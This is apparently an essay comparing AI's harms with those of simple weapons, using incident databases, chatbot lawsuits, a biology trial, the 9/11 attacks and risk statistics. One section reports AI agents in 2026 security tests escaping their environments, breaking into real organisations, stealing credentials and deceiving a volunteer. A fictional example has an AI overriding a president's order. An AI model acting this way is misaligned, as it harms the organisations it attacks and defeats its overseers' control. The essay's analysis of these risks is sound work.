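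The OECD's monitor contained about 17,000 incidents and hazards by September 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Most of the gap must come from differences in method, since both cover the same world. The OECD draws on a large feed of news articles, and its hazards include events that have not hurt anybody. One item from that month is a study in which AI agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand. Neither total is a count of deaths or victims.

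MIT uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database. About half the incidents are tagged as intentional, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of those that involve malicious people. Only 2 per cent of all the incidents happened before the system was released. MIT cautions that reporting is voluntary, which biases the sample. The bias is probably worst for accidents during testing, since outsiders seldom see them and developers have little reason to publicise them.

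### Cars and military targeting

The newest entries in the database include a fatal crash at a home in Texas, where the driver reportedly said the car's driver-assistance mode was on. In the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, a robotaxi struck two pedestrians, and the city then suspended the service. Another entry describes a collision that injured a cyclist in San Francisco. These cases show that automated vehicles have hurt people, but they don't give the total number of people harmed.

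A proper total would need crash reports from road-safety regulators, a record of whether the software was driving at the time, and a rule for counting crashes in which drivers trusted the software too much. Even then, it would not show whether automation had made the roads more dangerous, because some of these crashes may have replaced ones that human drivers would have had.

Deaths in war are a bigger gap in the count. The entry on the 28 February 2026 strike on the Iranian school describes an AI targeting system as "reportedly implicated". The Israeli army has used software to help select targets in Gaza, though the army says that people make the decisions. In cases like these, a bomb or missile kills the victims. To judge the software's contribution, we would need to know whether it proposed the target, how carefully an officer checked the target, and whether the army would have struck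 the same place anyway. Armies have good reason to keep these facts secret.

If software proposes the targets for a whole air campaign, it may contribute to more deaths than all other uses of AI combined. Anyone who gives a low total for AI is therefore making an assumption about targeting, and should state it.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Relatives, police and journalists have linked chatbots to about forty deaths since 2023, by a rough tally of publicly reported cases. Nearly all were suicides or killings of other people, in roughly equal numbers. Some of the links are much stronger than others. Eight of the deaths were in a single shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the killer's account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and the main complaint against the company is that it did not warn the police.

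Many of the other claims come from lawsuits, and courts have not yet tested most of them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* describes the suits filed that November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* covers a later case, in which a Colorado mother alleges that the chatbot romanticised death in conversations with her 40-year-old son. The widow of one of the two people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that OpenAI's product failed to recognise the threat from the gunman.

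OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued that any cause lay at least partly in his own "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of the product. Eight American states filed their own suits against the company in October 2026, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The states refer to the families' cases, but Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* points out that those allegations do not by themselves establish that OpenAI is liable.

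Some of these deaths may have had nothing to do with chatbots, because so many people use them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed clear signs of possible suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* reports that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 80,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it beforehand.

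By the same arithmetic, if chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1 per cent, they would cause about 800 extra deaths a year, far more than all the lawsuits allege. A 1 per cent reduction would save about as many lives. Either effect would be very hard to see in national statistics. A complete record of someone's conversations can be good evidence about that person's death, but adding up the cases in the lawsuits does not give the overall effect of chatbots on suicide.

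### Agents that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skill.

The July attack on Hugging Face was the largest. About 700 agents took part over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The investigators depended on the access OpenAI gave them. OpenAI published its own report on the same day but had still not disclosed everything,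 according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The victim's own account is the best source on the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, but had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials.

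At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and described an attacker using an unknown AI model. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and carried out the attack. Anyone sorting incidents by cause would have first classified the attack as misuse, then had good reason to reclassify it as loss of control after OpenAI's disclosure.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model's malicious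 code ran on 15 systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a model compromised a company's application. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it published. The other two had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, so similar intrusions elsewhere may have gone unrecorded.

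The cause of the Anthropic breaches is debatable. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) treats them as a malfunction caused by a badly configured test environment. Anthropic largely agrees, having found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. But the oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and continued the attack, which fits loss of control better than malfunction. The newest model stopped when it realised the same thing. Anthropic finds this encouraging but accepts that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

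The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst episode, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but says that several came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

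Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs, and break-ins in about 0.004 per cent of Anthropic's. AISI had given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, whereas Anthropic had meant to keep its models offline. Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents would do these things in ordinary use.

None of the organisations reports an injury. The damage was exposed data, stolen credentials and a great deal of cleanup work. Whether such agents are tools or users of tools matters for claim 2 but does not change the damage.

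### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Many warnings about AI misuse concern biological weapons, but no death from such weapons has been publicly traced to AI. The drug-design system proposed thousands of possible chemical agents, but only on a computer. Making something dangerous also takes practical skill, and a randomised trial has tested whether AI can provide it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Everyone worked without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet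 but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The main test was whether people could complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent. That gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

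Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

This is good evidence against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist over a summer. Participants in both groups even rated YouTube their most helpful resource. But only nine people finished the main sequence, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and people with AI tended to get further through the steps before failing. The trial also tested only beginners, so we can't infer how much AI would help trained chemists like those in Aum Shinrikyo. By the autumn of 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old.

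### AI's toll beside that of simple weapons

Even if every alleged link between a chatbot and a death proved true, the total would be about forty deaths in three and a half years. Outside war, guns kill that many people in about two hours. AI would match guns only if vehicle crashes and military targeting involving AI killed around 200,000 people a year, and nothing in the public record suggests a figure that large. The difference is large enough that Claim 1 holds despite the gaps in the data.

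But the figures for AI cover a very short period. ChatGPT has been available only since November 2022, and agents that can break into a company's systems are newer. Using yearly figures does not solve this, because the figure for AI may soon change a lot. How much such a short record can prove about later systems is a separate question, and those systems are arriving quickly. Only about a year passed between the start of the biology trial, in which chatbots barely helped beginners, and the attack on Hugging Face.

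## Separating the tool from its user: the box cutters of 11 September 2001

Claim 2 says that the danger lies in the user of a tool, and that the tool's sophistication adds little. We can't test this with a death toll, because every killing involves both a user and a tool. It is more useful to examine what each part of a single attack contributed. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a good choice because they are a famous case of small blades leading to mass death, and the evidence is unusually full. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry, reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people.

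### What the hijackers carried

Nineteen men hijacked four airliners that morning. Most of what we know about their weapons comes from passengers and flight attendants who phoned people on the ground. Callers from all four planes reported knives, and callers from two also reported Mace or a similar spray. Only one caller, a passenger on American Airlines Flight 77, mentioned box cutters. On three planes the hijackers claimed to have a bomb, but the FBI found no trace of explosives at the crash sites, and the 9/11 Commission thinks the bombs were probably fake. One caller from United Airlines Flight 93 thought the hijackers might have a gun. According to the Commission's *Notes*, the FBI found no evidence of a firearm at that crash site, but it did collect 14 knives or pieces of knives.

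*The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a preliminary statement by the 9/11 Commission's staff, hypothesizes that several hijackers carried ordinary pocket or utility knives. The airlines' checkpoint guide barred box cutters from the cabin but allowed pocket utility knives with blades shorter than four inches, and it didn't explain how to tell the two apart. In 1993 the authorities had considered banning all knives but decided against it because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have held up the queues.

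The box cutters may therefore have been a small part of the hijackers' equipment. The sceptic's example still largely holds, since a pocket knife is as simple as a box cutter. The fake bombs are more interesting, because they had no destructive power and could work only on people who believed they were real.

Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not Effective* gives the death toll as 2,974, excluding the hijackers. The Commission's figures add up to 246 passengers and crew on the four planes, also excluding the hijackers. About 92 per cent of the victims were therefore on the ground, out of reach of the hijackers' knives, and died because large aircraft full of fuel hit the buildings they were in.

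### What the plot needed besides blades

The attack cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000 over nearly two years, while the organisation was spending about $30 million a year. The Commission thinks al-Qaeda could easily have found the money elsewhere if it had lost one source of funding.

Other things were harder to obtain than box cutters. The 9/11 Commission does not include weapons in its list of what al-Qaeda's leaders needed for an attack on this scale. The list consists of people able to approve and supervise the attack, adequate communications, a system for recruiting and training, intelligence about the enemy, and the ability to move people and money.

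Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed the attack, said he had first imagined hijacking ten planes. Osama bin Laden approved a smaller version in the spring of 1999. The organisers collected airline timetables, flight-simulator software and films about hijackings. One of them tested airport security in Asia by carrying a box cutter in his toiletries kit. Officials glanced inside the kit and let him pass. Mohamed Atta, who later led the hijackers, emailed 31 American flight schools. The men chosen to overpower the crews learned to storm a cockpit, and practised with knives by butchering a sheep and a camel. Much of this history rests on what captured plotters told American interrogators, who tortured some of them, so it is less certain than the events aboard the planes.

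The plan also took advantage of habits in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, taught crews to give hijackers what they wanted, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the army. Experience supported this policy, because earlier hijackers had usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. One official said that "suicide wasn't in the game plan." Cockpit doors were weak, crews did not always lock them, and American Airlines' flight attendants carried keys. The country's 33 air marshals did not guard domestic flights.

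Finally, the hijackers booked transcontinental flights on the large Boeing models they had trained to fly. Because the flights were so long, each plane took off with up to 11,400 gallons (about 43,000 litres) of fuel.

### Taking the factors away one at a time

The blades were probably the easiest part of the plot to replace. If screeners had found every one, the hijackers would still have had a fake bomb, four or five fit men on each plane, and a crew under instructions to cooperate. Early in 2001, when stronger cockpit doors were proposed, an official of the pilots' union said he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around his flight attendant's neck. Some crews might have resisted unarmed men, however.

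Without trained pilots, the hijackers could have seized the planes but could not have aimed them. Al-Qaeda also planned an attack that needed no pilots, which gives a rough idea of what the hijackers could have done instead. Several of its volunteers were Yemenis, who had trouble getting American visas, so Mohammed wanted them to blow up airliners over Asia. If the hijackers of 11 September had destroyed their four planes in the air, they would have killed the 246 people on board, about a twelfth of the actual toll, and perhaps some people on the ground.

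Removing the planes makes a bigger difference. Gwern mentions a 2014 attack in Kunming, China, in which eight people with knives killed about 33. At that rate, nineteen attackers would kill about 80 people. The hijackers killed an average of 157 people each, nearly forty times as many per attacker. One massacre is a poor basis for a general rate, but even a rate several times higher would leave a large gap.

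The doors and the crews' training are harder to assess because the effect of each depended on the other. The Commission thinks a hardened door would have made little difference while crews followed the policy of cooperation, because they would have opened it. A policy of refusal might also have failed with the old doors, because several strong men could have broken one down or taken a key. A strong door combined with a rule against opening it would probably have kept the hijackers out of the cockpit.

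For the same reason, nobody can say what percentage of the disaster was due to the knives and what percentage to the men. The plan would have been impossible if the hijackers had not been willing to die, and without the aircraft the same men, equally willing to die, would perhaps have killed a few dozen people. Tool and user each greatly increased the effect of the other, so the danger can't be divided between them as Claim 2 implies. Nearly every factor here was necessary, so a writer can make any of them look decisive by removing it and leaving the rest in place. An analysis has therefore gone wrong if it stops at the factor its author wanted to blame.

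### Flight 93 and the cockpit door

The passengers on one plane, Flight 93, found out what the hijackers intended. The flight left Newark more than 25 minutes late, and the hijackers did not attack until 9:28, about forty minutes after the first plane had hit the World Trade Center. Passengers telephoned their families and learned what had happened in New York. They took a vote, according to one call, and rushed the cockpit at 9:57.

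The hijacker at the controls rolled the plane from side to side and pitched it up and down to knock the passengers over, but they continued their assault. About five minutes after the assault began, the hijackers crashed the plane into an empty field in Pennsylvania, some twenty minutes by air from Washington. The Commission believes the hijackers had been heading for the Capitol or the White House.

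In the seventy minutes between the first crash and the passengers' assault on Flight 93, the hijackers' method became much less effective, although their knives were the same, because the passengers now knew that cooperating would kill them. Flight 93 also had four hijackers instead of five, probably because a suspicious immigration inspector in Florida had turned the fifth away. Its late departure mattered too. On United Airlines Flight 175, a passenger told his mother that people were thinking of storming the cockpit, but he called only about four minutes before the plane hit the South Tower.

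The revolt saved the people in the target building, but all 40 passengers and crew died. Surprise was therefore essential for using a plane as a missile, but much less important for killing everyone on board. The revolt also counts against the strictest version of claim 2. The Commission believes the hijackers would have used a gun in those last minutes if they had had one. A small knife was enough while everyone cooperated, but with a better weapon the hijackers might have reached Washington even after people fought back.

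After the attacks, American regulators ordered airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003, and crews stopped assuming that every hijacker wanted to negotiate. Nobody has since flown a hijacked airliner into a building. We can't give the doors all the credit, because governments also tightened screening, expanded watch lists and attacked al-Qaeda. The doors can also protect a pilot who wants to crash the plane. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

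### The people as the danger

Sceptics can conclude from this that determined people don't need advanced technology, so the people are the danger. Some of the evidence supports them. Ordinary shops sold almost everything the hijackers brought aboard. Checkpoint screeners, who looked for weapons, let all nineteen through, but immigration officials, who looked at the person, hampered the plot. They turned away the probable fifth man for Flight 93 and refused a visa four times to Ramzi Binalshibh, a member of Atta's circle in Hamburg.

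Pinker defends a general version of this view in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his history of the decline of violence. In the last chapter he argues that weapons have had no consistent effect on how much violence there is. What matters is people's goals, because those who want to kill will find or invent the weapons they need, while others will leave theirs unused. He therefore looks for the causes of the decline in whatever has given "our peaceable motives the upper hand", as quoted in *Swords into Syllogisms*, The New Atlantis' review of the book.

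Pinker's point explains well how often people attack one another, but it is weaker at explaining how many die when they do. In 1993 Ramzi Yousef, an associate of Mohammed's, helped to bomb the World Trade Center. The bombers wanted to destroy the towers and killed six people. The attack in 2001 killed about 2,750 at the same site. The two groups differed in money and organisation, which may explain part of the difference, but both wanted to kill. Mohammed said he had learned from the first attack that explosives could be a problem and that he needed a new method.

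The new method depended on advanced technology. An airliner is a sophisticated machine that holds an enormous amount of energy, and the hijackers did not have to build or buy one because they could seize four that were already in service. The attacks are therefore a poor example of what people can do with simple weapons alone. The Rwandan genocide is a better example, although it required far more killers and the support of a state.

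The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2017) adds a caveat to Pinker in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* He argues that as technology becomes more powerful, a single attacker or a small group can do more damage. People could therefore become gentler on average while the worst of them became more dangerous, and Pinker's evidence on motives does not rule this out.

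Love also emphasizes people, tracing the dangers of AI to malice and carelessness. On malice, he points out that governments have already released computer viruses such as Stuxnet to attack industrial equipment, and he treats future AI weapons as a continuation of people's long history of killing each other with whatever technology they have. This is a fair description of misuse, but his example of carelessness is less convincing.

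Love imagines that the United States puts an AI in control of its nuclear missiles during the Cold War to guard against a surprise attack. When a reactor melts down and the power grid fails, the AI mistakes the disruption for a Soviet strike. The president orders it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so the AI infers that he is speaking under duress and launches the missiles. Love blames the resulting end of humanity on human incompetence, and sees no difference between this case and a faulty autopilot crashing a jet.

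He is right that the machine in the story isn't evil. But the president gives the correct order and can't make the machine obey, which is what people mean by loss of control. The designers may deserve all the blame, but preventing the disaster would still have meant changing the machine, or at least what it was allowed to control. Knowing whose mistake led to a harm doesn't show that the technology added little to it.

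A tool is also harder to separate from its user when the tool makes choices. A knife does not select a victim or look for another way in when a door is locked, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did roughly that, although people had built and started them. If the danger lies in whoever chooses the target and the means, then claim 2 gives us a reason to worry about such systems, because they make some of those choices.

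### Planning as the danger

People worried about AI can draw the opposite lesson from the same attack. Small knives, fake bombs and flying lessons had been available to thousands of groups for decades, but only al-Qaeda combined them in this way. Planning allowed it to cause a catastrophe with simple tools, and a superintelligence would plan far better than any terrorist.

This reading overstates how clever the plot was. The Commission describes the plotters' methods for handling money and avoiding notice as "not especially sophisticated" but good enough. Government reports had publicised the weaknesses of airport security for years. Using a plane as a weapon was not a new idea either. The FAA had considered suicide hijackings by March 1998, but later played down the threat because it had no sign that any group was thinking along those lines.

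Al-Qaeda lacked people and access more than it lacked ideas. Mohammed said that it had planned to use 25 or 26 hijackers, but it ended up with 19. At least nine other Saudis whom bin Laden had apparently chosen did not take part, because they backed out, couldn't get travel documents, or lost their places. Better planning might have solved some of these problems, but it couldn't have guaranteed visas or stopped frightened volunteers from leaving.

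The main objection to treating superintelligence as pure planning ability is that intelligence does not by itself supply access, materials or willing helpers. Torres partly answers this by arguing that a superintelligence would need no body, because it could act through any electronic device within its reach, from laboratory equipment to nuclear warning systems. It would also be fast. Torres calculates that a computer simulating a human brain could finish the work of an eight-year doctorate in under five minutes, which means running more than 800,000 times as fast as a brain.

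Thinking faster would have helped the hijackers less than this suggests. Visa interviews, flying lessons and cell cultures take about as long however quickly the planner thinks. But an attack carried out entirely through computers has few such delays, so much of the disagreement depends on how much harm someone could do through computers alone, and how many important devices people will connect to them. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "within reach". A warning system that engineers have kept off every outside network is not within reach merely because it is electronic.

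The need for willing helpers is a weaker obstacle than it appears, because much of al-Qaeda's help came from people who did not know what they were helping with. Flight schools taught its pilots, and American banks opened accounts for the hijackers in their own names. A man in Dubai who arranged tickets and traveller's cheques reportedly assumed that something big was coming in the United States but did not know what. By Mohammed's account, even the men who overpowered the crews did not learn the full plan until they reached America. An AI with money could hire people in the same way, giving each a harmless-looking piece of the work.

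The hijackers had sworn to die, and nobody can recruit people that committed simply by advertising. Ordinary helpers can also refuse, as a software volunteer did when an AI agent in a British test tried to trick him in July 2026. An AI would not need suicidal helpers if it could fly the plane itself, but whether it could would depend on how the plane worked and who controlled it.

### Why most terrorists kill so few

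Gwern's essay supports the sceptic's objection with figures. A database covering 1968 to 2004 contains more than 19,000 terrorist attacks, about 35 per cent of which injured anybody. The attacks of 11 September were by far the deadliest, and Gwern regards them as a fluke. Even so, they killed only as many people as American car accidents kill in 29 days. Many terrorist groups have had money, training and years to prepare, and have still killed fewer people than lone murderers who prepared very little.

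Some of Gwern's comparisons are unfair. The essay compares typical terrorist attacks with lone murderers who are among the deadliest on record, such as the Norwegian who killed 77 people in 2011, and this makes terrorists look less effective than they are. A database of attacks also includes many that were never meant to hurt anyone. Still, it is hard to dispute the general finding that a group may have a violent cause and considerable resources and yet do little damage.

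Anthrax is a far more advanced weapon than a pocket knife, and the anthrax letters of 2001 caused panic across the United States. Yet they killed five people, about 0.17 per cent as many as the hijackers had killed a few weeks earlier. Neither the sophistication of a weapon nor the intent of its user is a reliable guide to the number of deaths.

Gwern explains the low tolls by arguing that most terrorists do not put killing first. They want companionship, excitement and spectacle, so boring methods don't appeal to them. More generally, Gwern thinks ordinary people have great destructive power but rarely use it, because they would have to give up everything else they value. Real fanatics are rare, but they are very effective when they appear.

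If this explanation is right, the low death tolls are some comfort about human terrorists, including those who might use AI, because giving better plans to people who don't much want to carry them out may change little. The explanation is less comforting about machines. Software that pursues an objective has no friends to impress and no comforts to give up, so we can't assume it would have the half-heartedness that may partly protect us from human terrorists.

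### Goals without malice

A machine would be dangerous in this way only if it pursued a harmful goal. Shermer thinks this unlikely because programmers would have no reason to give a machine human emotions, and Torres quotes a similar remark that Pinker made in 2015. Pinker wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself." In his view, people who expect a clever machine to seize power are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto it.

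Atta illustrates Pinker's point. He had a degree in architectural engineering and had worked as an urban planner in Cairo. His education may have helped him organise an attack on a city, but it did not make him want to.

Torres worries instead about goals that leave something out. A self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport as fast as possible might run people over, because nobody told it not to. The designers would have to add that rule and many others that human drivers take for granted.

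Pinker's premise supports Torres's argument at least as much as Shermer's. If intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, it also does not bring a desire to spare people. How the machine treats people then depends on which goals its builders manage to give it.

Torres goes too far, however, in suggesting that a machine with 90 per cent of our values might be no safer than one with none. Torres compares this to dialling nine of a telephone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. Telephone numbers are unusual in this way, since nearly correct directions to a friend's house will usually get you close to it. Torres does not show that human values are more like telephone numbers than like directions. The hijackings can't help us to decide, because the hijackers intended to kill and were not following a harmless instruction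 that went wrong.

### Human failings and human control

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so we can work on the failings and worry less about the machines. That would make much of this dispute unnecessary. The hijackings fit the premise about human failings very well. The plotters were malicious. The screeners at Washington's Dulles airport did barely adequate work. The FAA had only 12 names on its list of people barred from flying, while the State Department had some 60,000 on its list of known and suspected terrorists.

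The attacks fit the second half of the argument badly. The failing that mattered most, the malice of al-Qaeda's leaders, was also the hardest to reduce, and American officials had spent years looking for ways to capture or kill bin Laden. Regulators could require stronger cockpit doors without improving anyone's character or judgment. Even when people are the whole cause of a danger, the best remedy may be to change the equipment. The same could be true of AI, so even if the argument's first premise is correct, the most useful work might still be on the machines.

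Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that human control of AI can work even if human character does not improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People decide how much power a machine gets. Engineers can restrict its access, monitor its behaviour, and build in ways to stop it when something goes wrong, as they already do with other hazardous systems. On this view, we do not have to be sure that the machine has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave time to learn from failures.

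The history of the cockpit door supports them, since regulators could keep most future hijackers away from the controls without understanding the mind of each one. The morning of 11 September supports them less. The FAA also believed in several layers of security, so that no single failure would be fatal. Its computerised screening picked out more than half of the hijackers, but this led only to extra care with their checked bags, because officials assumed that a bomber would not board a plane he meant to destroy. The policy of cooperating with hijackers also assumed that they wanted to live. Adding layers does little good if several of them depend on the same mistaken belief.

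Controls on AI could also depend on a single mistaken belief. In the 2026 tests, Anthropic thought its models were offline when they were not, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them. Nobody was hurt, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for systems that still have little power. Their argument therefore depends less on how intelligent the machines become than on what people connect them to. It would be much weaker if companies began giving agents control of laboratories, weapons or power grids before anyone had shown that people could reliably take it back.

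## Comparing average losses with worst cases

People who defend claim 3, that a danger without a record of harm deserves little weight, usually rank dangers by average past deaths per year. This works well for dangers that kill about the same number of people every year, but it can fail badly when a few rare disasters cause most of the deaths. One example is the long-running argument comparing the dangers of terrorists and furniture.

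### Furniture and terrorists

The comparison holds that an American is more likely to be killed by falling furniture than by a terrorist. The Council on Foreign Relations' *You Might Have Missed* says that its author first made the comparison in 2012 and did not mean to belittle terrorism. WHYY's *Terrorism in perspective* reports that falling furniture killed 92 Americans in the first decade of the century, while jihadist attacks on American soil after 11 September 2001 killed 45. In Good Authority's *You're more likely to be fatally crushed by furniture* (2015), Andrew Shaver adds that fear of terrorism can also kill. Millions of Americans avoided flying after the 11 September attacks, and many drove instead. The risk scholar Gerd Gigerenzer calculated that the extra road accidents killed more people than had died aboard the four hijacked planes.

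Shaver counts only deaths since 11 September. The blogger Scott Alexander objected to this in "Terrorists vs. Chairs", a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, because it starts the count the day after the worst attack on record. By his estimate, terrorists kill 5 to 10 Americans a year if the count starts on 12 September 2001, and about 200 a year if it starts on 10 September. He thinks neither date is fair and doubts that an obviously fair one exists. His clearest example is Haiti, where an earthquake killed about 100,000 people on 12 January 2010. A count that began the next day would include almost no earthquake deaths, but that would be a terrible reason to stop preparing for earthquakes.

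*Terrorism and Bathtubs*, a sceptical 2018 article by Mueller and Stewart, reports that terrorists killed about 8 people a year in the United States from 2002 to 2016, but 74 a year from 1970 to 2016. WHYY puts deaths from furniture at about 9 a year. Terrorism is therefore slightly less deadly than furniture over the shorter period but eight times as deadly over the longer one, and a ranking that depends so heavily on the starting year is suspect. Bathtubs are a better choice for the sceptic, because 431 Americans drowned in them in 2011, more than terrorists killed per year in either period.

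Alexander's influenza example needs correcting. He puts worldwide deaths at 20,000 in an ordinary year and 100 million in the 1918 pandemic, so including 1918 multiplies the century's average annual deaths by about fifty. The World Health Organization estimates 290,000 to 650,000 deaths in an ordinary year, and a common estimate for 1918 is 50 million. With those figures, including the pandemic roughly doubles the average, which is still a large effect for one outbreak.

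He also calculates that giant asteroids kill about 100 people a year on average, although none has ever killed anyone. One strikes roughly every ten million years, and a strike today might kill a billion people. Craters show how often asteroids hit the Earth, so he can estimate the average without a record of deaths. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, though Alexander includes it among the dangers whose rare disasters people neglect.

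An article in Motherboard, Vice's technology site, claims that people are more likely to die under a couch than in a terrorist attack, concludes that they fear the wrong things, and recommends superintelligence as something to fear more. But superintelligence has killed nobody, so a count of deaths would rank it below both couches and terrorists. The article's argument has to rely on expected harm, as does its claim that an asteroid is more likely to kill the average person than lightning is. That claim depends heavily on the estimate used. Alexander's asteroid figure implies about four American deaths a year, fewer than the 31 that Mueller and Stewart count from lightning.

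### What thirty years of records would show

The two invented dangers from the discussion of expected harm show how badly an accurate record can mislead. Danger A kills 100,000 people every year. Danger B has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing one billion people, so its expected harm is a million deaths a year, ten times A's.

Suppose officials keep perfect records of both dangers for thirty years. A will have killed three million people, and there is a 97 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 30) that B will have killed nobody. Officials who rank the two dangers by these records will almost certainly get the order wrong. Longer records help only slowly, because B has an even chance of happening at least once in about 700 years, and a 95 per cent chance in about 3,000.

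The records also provide very little evidence of how likely B is. If B's yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000, B is ten times as harmful as A on average, and thirty years without a disaster are 97 per cent likely. If the chance is one in 100,000, B is a tenth as harmful as A, and thirty years without a disaster are 99.97 per cent likely. Someone who began by thinking the two probabilities equally plausible should therefore be only about 51 per cent confident in the lower one after thirty years without a disaster.

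The absence of an attack so far is much better evidence against high probability estimates than against low ones. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorism or other means, at 20 per cent a year. Mueller and Stewart point out that this implied a 91 per cent chance over the next eleven years, and no such explosion happened. They also cite Graham Allison of Harvard, who judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not.

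These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasters who give high numbers, but not to dismiss the danger. Alexander has a friend who worries about terrorists stealing a nuclear weapon and killing three million people. One such attack per century would average 30,000 deaths a year. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, eleven years without one would be about 90 per cent likely, so the lack of an attack in that time is only weak evidence against the friend's view.

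### Heavy tails and the power law

Danger B either kills a billion people or kills nobody. Most real dangers cause losses of many sizes, so comparing them requires knowing how quickly the larger losses become rare. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when a few rare events account for much of the total, and past averages can then mislead. Adult height is not heavy-tailed. Measuring another thousand people will barely change the average, because nobody is a hundred times taller than anybody else.

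One common heavy-tailed pattern is the *power law*. If *x* is the number of people an event kills, the probability of an event of that size is

Pr(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α), for *x* ≥ *x*_min

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *x*_min is the size above which the pattern holds. The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Among events above *x*_min, the share that kill at least *x* people is (*x*/*x*_min)^(1−α). Events at least ten times as large are about one twenty-fifth as common if α is 2.4, and about three-tenths as common if α is 1.53.

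The difference between those two values matters a great deal for averages, because the average is finite only when α is above 2. With an α of 2.4, each tenfold increase in size brings ten times the deaths per event but only a twenty-fifth as many events, so larger events add less and less to the total. With an α of 1.53, each tenfold step contributes about three times as many deaths as the one before, so the average keeps rising as the record gets longer, jumping whenever a new largest event occurs.

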